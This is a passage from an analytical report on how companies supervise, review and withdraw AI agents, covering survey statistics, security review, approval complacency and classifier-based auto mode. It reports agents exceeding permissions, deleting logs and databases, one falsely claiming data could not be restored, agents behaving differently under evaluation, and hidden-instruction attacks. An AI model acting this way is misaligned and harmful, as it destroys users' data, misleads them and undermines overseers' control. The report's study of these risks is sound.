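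Reorganising work is also costly and slow. Young (2026), who works for a consultancy and proposes his own way of measuring adoption, gathers several figures on this in *Adoption Telemetry*. The analyst firm S&P Global Market Intelligence found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The workplace-monitoring company ActivTrak found that 57% of employees who use AI spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. The research firm Gartner predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and inadequate risk controls, though Young points out that Gartner did not publish how it derived the number.

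Young concludes that AI projects fail because of organisations rather than the technology, and calls this "no longer contested". The engineers in Pan and colleagues' study would disagree, perhaps mostly because the two bodies of evidence come from different stages of adoption. A company first has to find a use for an agent and rearrange work around it, and many get no further. Those that do then find that the agent is not dependable enough to leave alone. Computing costs play only a small part at this second stage, since the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed described the expense of running models as negligible beside the experts' salaries.

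Some companies may be waiting because they believe everyone else is. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a trial within a December 2025 survey in which about 80% of firms underestimated how many of their competitors used AI, by 18 percentage points on average. Firms that learned how much their competitors had already invested raised their own investment plans, which suggests that danger was not their main reason for holding back.

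### Which limits better models would remove

If unreliability is what keeps agents on ten steps, better models should lengthen the run, and quickly. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that one wrong step spoils the job. It then completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ, so the longest run that still succeeds with probability S is

n = ln S / ln p

A company that wants nine jobs in ten to come out right can allow an agent about 10 steps per job if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and about 105 if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Cutting errors to a tenth therefore allows runs about ten times as long. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes and tend to repeat others, so these figures are approximate, but fewer errors still allow longer runs. This kind of limit only delays autonomy, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly AI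 developers reduce errors.

The limit on autonomy should loosen first where work is quick and easy to check. Pan and colleagues note that a compiler and a set of tests can check a coding agent's work within minutes, whereas a mistake by an agent that handles insurance approvals comes to light only when a patient's treatment is delayed or money is lost. Companies also take time to adopt better models. Some of the interviewed teams kept running old models because a newer one had broken an agent built around the older model's behavior.

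Liability behaves differently. Take a refund of $2,000, large enough that a wrong one hurts, and say that a clerk's check costs $2 and catches every error. The check is worth paying for as long as the expected loss without it is more than $2. Now suppose that a mistake with no person behind it would also expose the retailer to $50,000 in legal costs. (All these amounts are invented.)

| Agent's error rate | Expected loss, refund only | Expected loss with legal costs |
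|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $20 | $520 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 | $52 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.20 | $5.20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Without the legal costs, the retailer can drop the check once the agent errs less than once in 1,000 refunds, but with them it should wait until the rate is below one in 26,000. If errors halved every year, reaching the lower rate would take another 4.7 years. So this sort of liability greatly delays autonomy but doesn't prevent it, and a court ruling or a change in the law could bring the date forward or push it back even if the agent stayed the same.

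Some obligations do not depend on the error rate. If a regulation or contract requires a named person to sign, that person must sign whether the agent errs once in ten cases or once in a million. The safety-regulated company with the malfunction agents is in a similar position, because its rules require known limits on how a tool behaves, and a better average score does not supply them. However much the models improve, this constraint will remain unless engineers find a way to document such limits for AI models or regulators accept statistical evidence instead, either of which might happen one day.

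Pan and colleagues suspect that companies will keep human supervision as a deliberate design principle even after agents' current faults are fixed. They may be right, but their interviewees supervise agents because nobody can yet test agents' work well and because agents lack specialist knowledge, and developers are working to change both. The evidence for a permanent human role is much stronger in the few jobs where someone outside the company requires it.

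## Security review, and the agents that avoid it

A retailer's security staff usually have to approve a refund agent's access to the payments system before the retailer can learn how reliable the agent is. Companies arrange this review differently, but it commonly consists of a request, a check of data and permissions, an assessment of the vendor, testing, sign-off and monitoring. The closest thing to an official standard is the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its allies. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency that helped write the guidance, released it on 1 May (CISA, 2026). Following it is voluntary.

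Evidence on how reviews go in practice is much weaker. Much of it comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit with corporate members, which published four surveys on agents between February and April. Strata Identity, Aembit, Zenity and Token Security, which all sell identity or security tools, each paid for one. According to all four press releases, companies' existing controls cannot keep up with agents. That may be true, but the claim also helps the sponsors sell their tools.

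### The refund agent goes through review

The review starts when the customer service manager asks for the agent. Security staff can refuse, or ask whether the job needs an agent. The allied agencies recommend considering lower-risk solutions, including dropping a low-value process. A retailer could, for instance, pay a refund whenever the warehouse scans a returned parcel, without using a language model. This stage is weak because the manager may start using an agent without asking.

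Next, the reviewers decide what the agent may read and change, which is their best chance to narrow the project. They might let it see orders but not card numbers, and cap each refund at $50. The agencies want every agent to have its own identity, the minimum access for its task, and credentials that expire when the job is done. In one of their scenarios, a company has an agent that installs software updates and can change any file on its machines. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee has no authority to order this.

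Access this broad seems to be common. Nearly three quarters of respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the alliance's report on a survey sponsored by Zenity, found that 53% of organisations had agents that exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes". That survey collected 445 responses from IT and security staff in September and November 2025. An agent cannot exceed the permissions it was actually granted unless it finds a security hole, so in most of these cases the company probably checked permissions carelessly and granted more than it intended.

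The press release for the same survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), reports that only 8% said their agents never exceeded their scope. Zenity's chief executive concluded that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That figure counts everyone who did not answer "never", including those whose agents only sometimes exceed their scope, which is not routine.

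If the retailer buys its agent, the reviewers also assess the seller. They can reject it, or approve only particular tools and versions, as the agencies recommend. They may accept a security certificate from the seller, as companies do from cloud providers. But products change after the assessment. A help-desk program that the retailer approved years ago as ordinary software could gain an agent in a routine update. Attackers also publish malicious tools under names that resemble real ones, and the agencies warn that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions.

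The reviewers then test the agent in a sealed copy of the system and try to talk it into paying refunds it should refuse. They can postpone the launch or remove any function that fails. The agencies acknowledge that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation and that many test methods are sensitive to small changes in wording. They write that such gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

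Even a perfect test method would need many cases. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent tests, a company can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be 1%, which is 20 wrong refunds a day for an agent that handles 2,000 requests a day. The retailer that feared $50,000 in legal costs wanted fewer than one error in 26,000, so it would need 78,000 clean tests. It could collect that many in 39 days of live work if clerks checked every refund and missed nothing. This is a good argument for the phased deployment that the agencies recommend.

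Someone then has to sign off on the agent, and can limit the approval to a single product line, say, or require clerks to approve each refund. The agencies advise companies to settle in advance who is legally accountable, and to let people, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. In practice, ownership is often unclear. In Zenity's survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Security chiefs have a reason to be strict, because they answer for breaches and get little credit for savings. But whoever signs off is also under pressure to approve. Of the 2,000 technology executives IBM (2026) surveyed, 80% had orders from their chief executive to transform the business with AI.

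After launch, staff should monitor the agent and reduce its access or autonomy if it fails. This requires knowing which actions were the agent's. In Aembit's survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent* (2026). In Zenity's survey, 58% of respondents said that detecting and responding to an incident took five hours or more. The refund agent would handle about 400 requests in five hours.

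In January, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security staff for Token Security about what happens when an agent goes beyond its scope. About 38% of respondents require a person's approval, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. Only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents, so an agent can keep its access to payments after its project ends.

### How often review changes the outcome

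Avner (2026), in *New Apono Report Reveals 98% of Cybersecurity Leaders Are Slowing Agentic AI*, gives the most dramatic figure. Apono, which has since become part of the password company 1Password, sells software that controls access to company systems, so it benefits if people believe that poor access control is holding agents back. In December 2025, an outside firm surveyed 250 senior security professionals for Apono, all at organisations with at least 250 employees.

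The 98% combines the 77% of respondents who said security and data concerns had moderately slowed agent projects or added scrutiny with the 21% who reported significant delays or reduced scope. A company that only added one form to its approval process could be in the 98%. Only the 21% clearly reported a different outcome for their projects, and with sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 26%. The published findings don't include the number of projects that security staff rejected outright.

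Respondents also had a professional interest in the answer, since slowing risky projects is part of their job. All 250 agreed that attacks on agents' workflows would be more damaging than traditional cyberattacks. Such unanimity usually means that the question was leading or vague, and Mitchell (2026), in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*, notes that the report did not detail which attacks they had in mind.

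Okta's similar *Survey* (2026) produced a lower figure, with 69% of 150 IT and security decision-makers saying that security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Okta sells identity software, so it has much the same interest as Apono. The figure is probably lower because Okta's sample included IT staff and Okta counted only slower adoption, not extra review steps.

The Ponemon Institute's *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026) has a much larger sample, of 1,878 IT and security staff, and includes every survey question. OpenText, which sells security and data management software, sponsored it. Only about 3% of the people Ponemon contacted in November 2025 ended up in the sample, and Ponemon screened out organisations with no plans to adopt AI.

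Ponemon's best-known finding about agents is that 43% of respondents whose organisations had no plans to adopt them cited a lack of proper risk and security controls as a main reason. ASIS's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* attributes this to "nearly half of respondents", but only 19% were asked the question, so a lack of controls was a main reason for not adopting agents at about 8% of the organisations. The 43% is also less impressive than it looks, because respondents had to pick two reasons from a list of six, and each reason would have got 33% if everyone had picked at random.

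Another 43% of respondents said their organisation would adopt agents in the future. These companies may be delaying because of security, but Ponemon did not ask them why.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that reviews are thorough. Half the respondents said their organisation did not take a risk-based approach to AI. Where it did, 81% of those at supervisor level or above said this included policies and procedures for using AI, compared with 41% of technicians and other staff. Either those staff do not know the rules, or some of the rules are written down but rarely applied. Together, the surveys suggest that security review adds work to most agent projects and substantially changes perhaps a fifth of them.

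### Do built-in controls make agents safer?

Some companies are replacing committees with limits that software enforces. For example, a payments system can reject any agent refund above $50 without a person reviewing each case. IBM, which sells software and consulting for building such controls, reports that organisations that embed control in their AI systems this way have 25% fewer incidents, while for those that rely on manual governance, the risk rises as they use more AI.

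The 25% figure is in IBM's press release but not in the full study, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026). In the study, IBM warns readers not to treat the relationships it reports as proof of direct causality. It is also unclear whether the organisations have 25% fewer incidents in total or per agent. The difference matters because IBM says they run 16 times as many agents.

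| If "25% fewer" refers to | Incidents per agent | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 95% lower | 25% lower |
| Incidents per agent | 25% lower | 12 times as many |

Controls alone are unlikely to explain a 95% reduction per agent. The two groups more likely run different kinds of agents. For example, companies with better controls might run hundreds that summarise documents, while the others run a few that move money. If the figure is per agent, the companies with better controls have far more incidents overall because they run many more agents. Companies whose agents had caused little trouble may also have felt free to deploy more of them, and companies with good engineers probably have both better controls and fewer failures.

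IBM counts an unintended or harmful event as an incident only if a human had to correct it, so a bad refund that software reverses by itself is not counted. Automatic correction is useful, but it lowers the incident counts of automated companies even when their agents make just as many mistakes.

Companies probably miss most incidents. The average organisation in the study reported 54 in a year. IBM says organisations expect to run 1,661 agents on average by 2027, up 38%, which implies about 1,200 today. If each makes 100 decisions a day, at the low end of IBM's description, staff corrected about one decision in 800,000. Agents are far less reliable than that. Companies with better monitoring should notice more of their failures, so the comparison could understate what controls achieve. A company could test the controls properly by introducing them first in randomly chosen departments and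 comparing serious incidents per agent across departments.

If IBM is right about the direction, good controls are a poor way to keep agent numbers down, because while they make each agent safer, they also remove a reason to have few.

### Agents that nobody approved

Security staff can slow only the agents they know about. More than two thirds of the executives in IBM's study said business units bypass the IT department to adopt AI. In Zenity's survey, 54% of organisations reported having between 1 and 100 agents that they had not approved.

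The most quoted figure comes from Token Security's survey, in which 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see what agents they had. The press release's headline, "82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents", slightly misstates the result, because respondents were reporting agents they had already discovered.

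A single agent is enough to put a company in the 82%. If a company has 100 teams, and each has a 2% chance of setting up an agent without telling anyone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The survey is therefore consistent both with widespread evasion and with almost everyone following the rules.

An agent can be unknown without an employee having broken a rule. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation and scripting environments (51%), and 40% cited purchased software with built-in automation. Some of these agents were probably just missing from a list.

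Early in 2026, several companies went further than review and banned one agent, OpenClaw. It is an open-source personal agent, earlier called Clawdbot and then MoltBot, that can control a computer. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to take the initiative, based on what it knows about its user's life. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) and the security company Adversa AI both name Naver, Kakao and Danggeun as companies that banned it. Adversa also reports that China's industry ministry barred OpenClaw from banks, state-owned enterprises and government agencies, while cities such as Shenzhen offered subsidies to businesses building on it.

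The evidence for a ban at Meta is thinner. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary, includes Meta among the companies that banned the agent. Wired, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, reported only that a Meta executive told his own team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Later that month Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, recounted how OpenClaw suddenly began mass-deleting her messages. Nothing in these reports suggests that she had broken a rule.

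A ban on using OpenClaw on company laptops does not cover an employee's own computer. Jason Grad, who runs a start-up, told his 20 employees to keep the agent off company hardware and away from accounts linked to work. He has no easy way to check whether they follow the second instruction. None of these reports measures whether employees used OpenClaw less after the bans.

### Does strict review drive agents out of sight?

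If a review takes two months and a manager can set up an agent in an afternoon, the manager has a reason to skip the review. IBM describes companies as caught between letting business units move ahead without oversight and slowing everyone down with heavier review. But none of the published survey results compare unsanctioned use at strict and lenient companies, so they do not show that strictness causes it.

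Zenity's survey offers some evidence against the idea that strict review drives employees to use unapproved agents. Only 31% of organisations had formally adopted a policy on agents, while more than half had unsanctioned agents. Many companies had no formal policy to enforce, so their employees were probably not avoiding a strict review. A lack of rules can also lead to unapproved agents.

Strict review can still reduce harm if some employees avoid it, as long as enough others comply or give up. Suppose 100 teams want an agent. Each unreviewed agent does $1,000 of harm a year, a light review cuts this to $400, and a strict one cuts it to $200. (The figures are invented.)

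| | Pass review | Avoid review | Give up | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light review | 90 | 10 | 0 | $46,000 |
| Strict review, few avoid it | 50 | 20 | 30 | $30,000 |
| Strict review, many avoid it | 50 | 45 | 5 | $55,000 |

With these numbers, strict review does more harm than good once more than 36 teams avoid it. A company that counted only the agents it had approved would not notice, because the harm from those agents falls from $36,000 to $10,000 in both strict cases.

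Companies can make avoiding review less attractive by approving low-risk agents quickly. They can also make it harder by keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to any agent not on it, as the allied agencies recommend. This would stop an unapproved agent that tried to connect under its own identity, but not one that used an employee's login, because the company's systems would treat it as the employee. Most organisations in Aembit's survey could not clearly distinguish agents from employees. In August, after an incident of unintended agent behaviour, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended its advice to individuals, who may be the only reviewers of agents on their own computers. It told them to review and approve what their agents do.

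### A review that the law requires

A company can loosen its own review whenever it likes, unless the law requires that review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Annex III lists eight high-risk areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants falls within these areas, but a refund agent probably does not.

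Like other duties that do not depend on an agent's error rate, this one could become a lasting limit, but for most high-risk systems the Act requires only that a person be able to step in, not that a person approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent at level 4, which stops only when it is stuck or an action needs sign-off, could probably comply. Whether the overseer achieves anything depends on the company, and McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that this person needs a real job.

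The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the human-oversight obligations did not change. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

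Lawmakers promoted the amendment as a way to simplify the rules and protect Europe's competitiveness, so commercial pressure can delay a legal limit too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act excessive and wanted real changes, but concludes that the EU only gave itself more time. Until December 2027, a European company can use an agent to screen job applicants without appointing the overseer that the Act will require, although EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people.

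## How supervision changes with experience and after failures

Once the refund agent has passed review and gone live, the clerks who work with it decide every day how closely to watch it. They may watch it less after months without a visible mistake, and their managers may restrict or withdraw it after a bad failure. Most evidence on growing trust comes from programming, where the software records each approval, while most evidence on failures comes from surveys that software vendors paid for.

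### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the fullest data, covering late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on auto-approve to let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

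Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so have little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

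This is less reassuring than it could be, because most users seem to interrupt for more ordinary reasons than spotting a danger. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, the largest group (32%) came from users adding technical context or corrections, and the next largest (17%) from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. These users are paying attention to the work, but they might still miss a harmful command that looks routine, and nobody can interrupt an action that is over in a second.

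Part of the rise in auto-approve may also come from heavy users being more willing to auto-approve from the start, rather than from growing trust. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. In a hypothetical example, enthusiasts always auto-approve half their sessions and cautious users always auto-approve a tenth. If enthusiasts make up a quarter of new users, the average is 20%. If most cautious users run the agent only occasionally, so that enthusiasts make up 80% of those who reach 750 sessions, the average in that group is 42%, more than double, even though nobody has come to trust the agent more.

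A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), suggests how much such differences can matter. It covers about 400,000 sessions, and Claude rated how well each user understood the task. An expert's instruction set off about 12 actions by the agent, 140% more than the roughly five set off by a novice's. After the researchers adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9%, or about 41% in all. The study measured understanding of the task rather than months of experience with the agent, but a similar adjustment could shrink the auto-approve figures too.

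### The deployment overhang

The median turn stayed near 45 seconds throughout the period, so Anthropic looked at the longest turns instead. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall came from a doubling of the user base, which brought in a different mix of people, and from users returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

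Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, caution or habit is holding back autonomy that could arrive very quickly. For example, a retailer whose agent is already reliable enough to work alone could let it do so as soon as the retailer changed its mind.

Part of the argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly, when they should have jumped with new model releases if capability alone set the pace. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, part of a company that sells analytics to engineering managers, shows less steady growth in the company's own Claude Code data. The longest runs stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes with the model Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes after Opus 4.7 came out, and then settled near 90. Jellyfish takes this as a sign that new models extend autonomy, but 90 minutes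 is within the old range, so the temporary rise may only reflect users trying out the new model.

Jellyfish also found that some long runs involve little work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Measured by run length, a refund agent that waited all night for the warehouse to scan a parcel would look very autonomous.

Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, but Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. METR's estimate also assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. If failure is equally likely in every minute of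 a task, an agent that completes half of all five-hour tasks would reach a 90% success rate only on tasks of about 46 minutes. A company that needs 90% of jobs done right can therefore give its agents much less additional autonomy than the five-hour figure suggests.

Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. They gave the agent more autonomy and got better results. But Anthropic's models also improved in those months, so staff may have intervened less only because the agent had become more reliable, in which case there was no overhang to begin with.

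An overhang is most plausible in programming, where work is easiest to check. Anthropic says trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance. An overhang also cannot be large where agents still fail too often. Such failures were the main obstacle for the engineers in Pan and colleagues' study.

### How many actions carry a risk

To see what agents do outside Claude Code, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or sending a message. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

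Claude made all these judgments from the context of each call. When Anthropic's researchers checked samples by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. But a company may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Only 67% of calls on highly complex tasks had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest.

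The 0.8% is a share of actions, not of jobs, so it can understate how many jobs include an irreversible step. If a coding agent makes 100 tool calls and only the last one, which releases the software to customers, is irreversible, then 1% of its actions are irreversible but every job includes one. The refund agent might take only four actions, the last of which is a payment. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and agents that make many calls per job count for more in the sample than agents that make few. Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions.

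### Approval out of habit

Newer data suggest that many approvals are no longer real decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That could be right if 97% of the requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse when they read what they are asked to approve.

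Anthropic then tested this directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Once in each session, it replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People watch an automated system less carefully when it is usually right, especially if they have other work to do. Human-factors researchers call this complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed decades of the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it. Experienced users of coding agents may therefore be better at directing an agent without being better at catching its rare mistakes.

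Complacency can cancel out the benefit of a more reliable agent. Suppose a refund agent gets one case in 100 wrong and a watchful clerk catches 90% of the errors, so 10 bad refunds get through in every 10,000 cases. A better agent gets only one case in 1,000 wrong, but the clerk has grown bored and catches only 10% of the errors, so 9 bad refunds still get through in every 10,000 cases.

Anthropic responded by handing the approvals to another AI system. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In this experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the human tester would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone.

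The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and people guarding their own company's systems would probably do better. Anthropic also earns more when customers run its agents for longer. But Willison (2026), an independent developer commenting on the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. He is more doubtful that auto mode can stop attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. All 720 such attacks failed in a test that Anthropic commissioned, but Willison would like more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

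On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Beginners now start without manual approval, whereas in February they had to choose to give it up, and most did so slowly if at all. Companies on the Enterprise plan had to opt in at first, and their administrators can still set another default or turn auto mode off. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks bypassed entirely. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because the stream of permission requests was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

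Danger can therefore fall even when an approval step is removed. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier 116, so agents in auto mode could attempt nearly eight times as many before the same number got through. Business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, although its own experiment gives reason to doubt that they will do it well. A single classifier also has the same blind spots at every company that uses it, while inattentive employees miss different things.

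### How often companies withdraw an agent

The best-known figure on failures comes from Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses. In *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 74% of organisations that had deployed a customer-facing agent said they had had to shut one down or roll it back. According to *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the survey ran in January and covered 2,527 directors and executives, recruited by an outside panel, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch screened out organisations with no plans to use AI in customer communications.

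The 74% applies only to organisations that had reached deployment, not to all 2,527. About 62% of respondents had an agent live. If these are the organisations Sinch means, about 46% of the whole sample had withdrawn one. Sinch asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure" (*Production is where the real story starts*, 2026), so a company that switched off one of its 20 agents for an afternoon after such a failure should answer yes.

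| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of leaked personal or other data | 31% |
| Yes, because of false statements or risk to the brand | 22% |
| Yes, because nobody could trace what the agent had done | 16% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 4% |
| No | 24% |
| Don't know | 2% |

Among organisations that called their safeguards fully mature, 81% had withdrawn at least one agent. Sinch favours the explanation that these companies monitor their agents better and notice failures that others miss. That is plausible, but they may also have more agents. If each agent has a 13% chance of being withdrawn at some point, a company with 10 agents has a 75% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with 12 has an 81% chance, so two extra agents would account for the whole gap. Some companies may also have built their safeguards because of an earlier failure, which would produce the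 same pattern.

Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, argues instead that mature teams would withdraw fewer agents if governance were the solution, and that the real weakness is in the underlying data, integrations and other systems. Sinch sells in that part of the market. Sinch also says that mature companies withdraw more agents because they see more. If so, their withdrawal rate cannot show whether their safeguards prevent failures. Answers also differed by role, with 77% of technical leaders reporting a withdrawal, compared with 69% of business leaders.

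Figures for security incidents are higher still, and they vary a lot. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports a poll of cybersecurity leaders by ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company workflows and agents. In the poll, 88% of UK firms had had an incident in the past year, and only 36% could contain one within 24 hours. The corresponding figures for Germany are 92% and 28% (IT Finanzmagazin, *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten*, 2026).

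Other surveys give very different figures for the share of firms that report security incidents involving AI agents. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) puts it at about half, while a study by Economist Enterprise (2026), supported by the data security company Rubrik, puts it at 98% of large organisations. The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg reports 65% from another survey. Companies probably do not differ this much, so the results must depend heavily on who answers and what they count as an incident.

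British surveys suggest that many incidents do not lead companies to roll back an agent. In the European edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 38% of British leaders reported no rollbacks, so at most 62% had had one. ServiceNow's British figure for incidents was much higher, at 88%. The surveys asked different people about different kinds of agent, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. But ServiceNow's German figures also suggest that companies keep using agents after incidents. Nearly all the German companies had had an incident, yet 83% were running at least 100 agents and 29% were running more than 1,000.

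### What companies change after a failure

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building, during a "code freeze" in which it was supposed to change nothing. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered it manually. The app was only a demonstration, but he lost about 100 hours of work, as heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports.

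Replit had been using the same database for previews, testing and the live app. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was separating the development database from the live one, improving its system for restoring data, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. In its current documentation, Replit still describes a separate live database. For most apps, the agent can read this database through a copy that it cannot change.

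Replit limited what the agent could damage but still let it do most of its work unsupervised. This kind of limit has a good chance of lasting because it barely inconveniences users. An approval step adds a little time to every action, and people look for ways around it. Replit also applied the change to customers generally, including those who had never had a failure. The incident was probably not the only cause, since heise online reports that the separation was already under way.

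A fix at one vendor does not protect the customers of others. In 2026, a company founder described how Cursor, another coding agent, deleted his firm's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single command to the hosting provider. Users who let an agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong would not have had time to react. The agent could not have done this damage without access to the backups.

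McDonald's withdrew its whole AI ordering system from its drive-throughs after a wave of viral videos of the system's mistakes, according to Sinch's *The rollback rate is the wrong metric*. Unlike Replit, which could fix a specific fault in how it stored data, McDonald's had no single fault to remove from a system that misheard customers. Customers could also see the mistakes, which gave McDonald's a reason to act that it would not have had if the errors had appeared only in a log.

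### Whether withdrawn agents come back

Most companies that withdraw an agent seem to keep using agents. Sinch divided its respondents into companies with a live agent (62%) and companies planning to have one, and reported withdrawals for organisations that had reached production. If those organisations are the same 62%, every company that reported a withdrawal still had at least one agent running when it answered. Such a company might have repaired the old agent, bought a new one, or withdrawn only one of several. Sinch excluded organisations with no plans for agents, so its sample would miss any company that gave them up for good.

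Some companies respond to a failure by looking for a new supplier. Sinch found that 91% of those that had rolled back an agent had evaluated a new communications provider or were doing so. But 86% of all respondents had at least had exploratory talks with one in the past year, so a failure may make little difference. Companies have a strong incentive to bring the agent back, because human staff have to take over every conversation it was handling. A retailer that has already laid off its refund clerks, for example, would want it back within days. More work for human staff was the most common main consequence of a failure, at 35%, just ahead of damage to reputation.

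Agents probably return with more controls. In Sinch's survey, 84% of engineering teams spent at least half their time building safeguards, and teams with agents in production spent more time on this than teams still preparing to launch. Sinch calls this a "guardrail tax" and sells products meant to reduce it, so it has a reason to exaggerate the burden. Still, the finding fits the case of Replit, which responded to a failure with more engineering rather than a smaller role for its agent.

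Failures have not made companies spend less on AI either, and companies appear to accept them as a routine part of using agents. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports from the same survey that 98% of organisations were increasing their AI investment in 2026. In the Economist Enterprise study, 90% of leaders said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, and nine in ten expected more incidents whatever safeguards they put in place.

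## Insurance as a limit on risky agents

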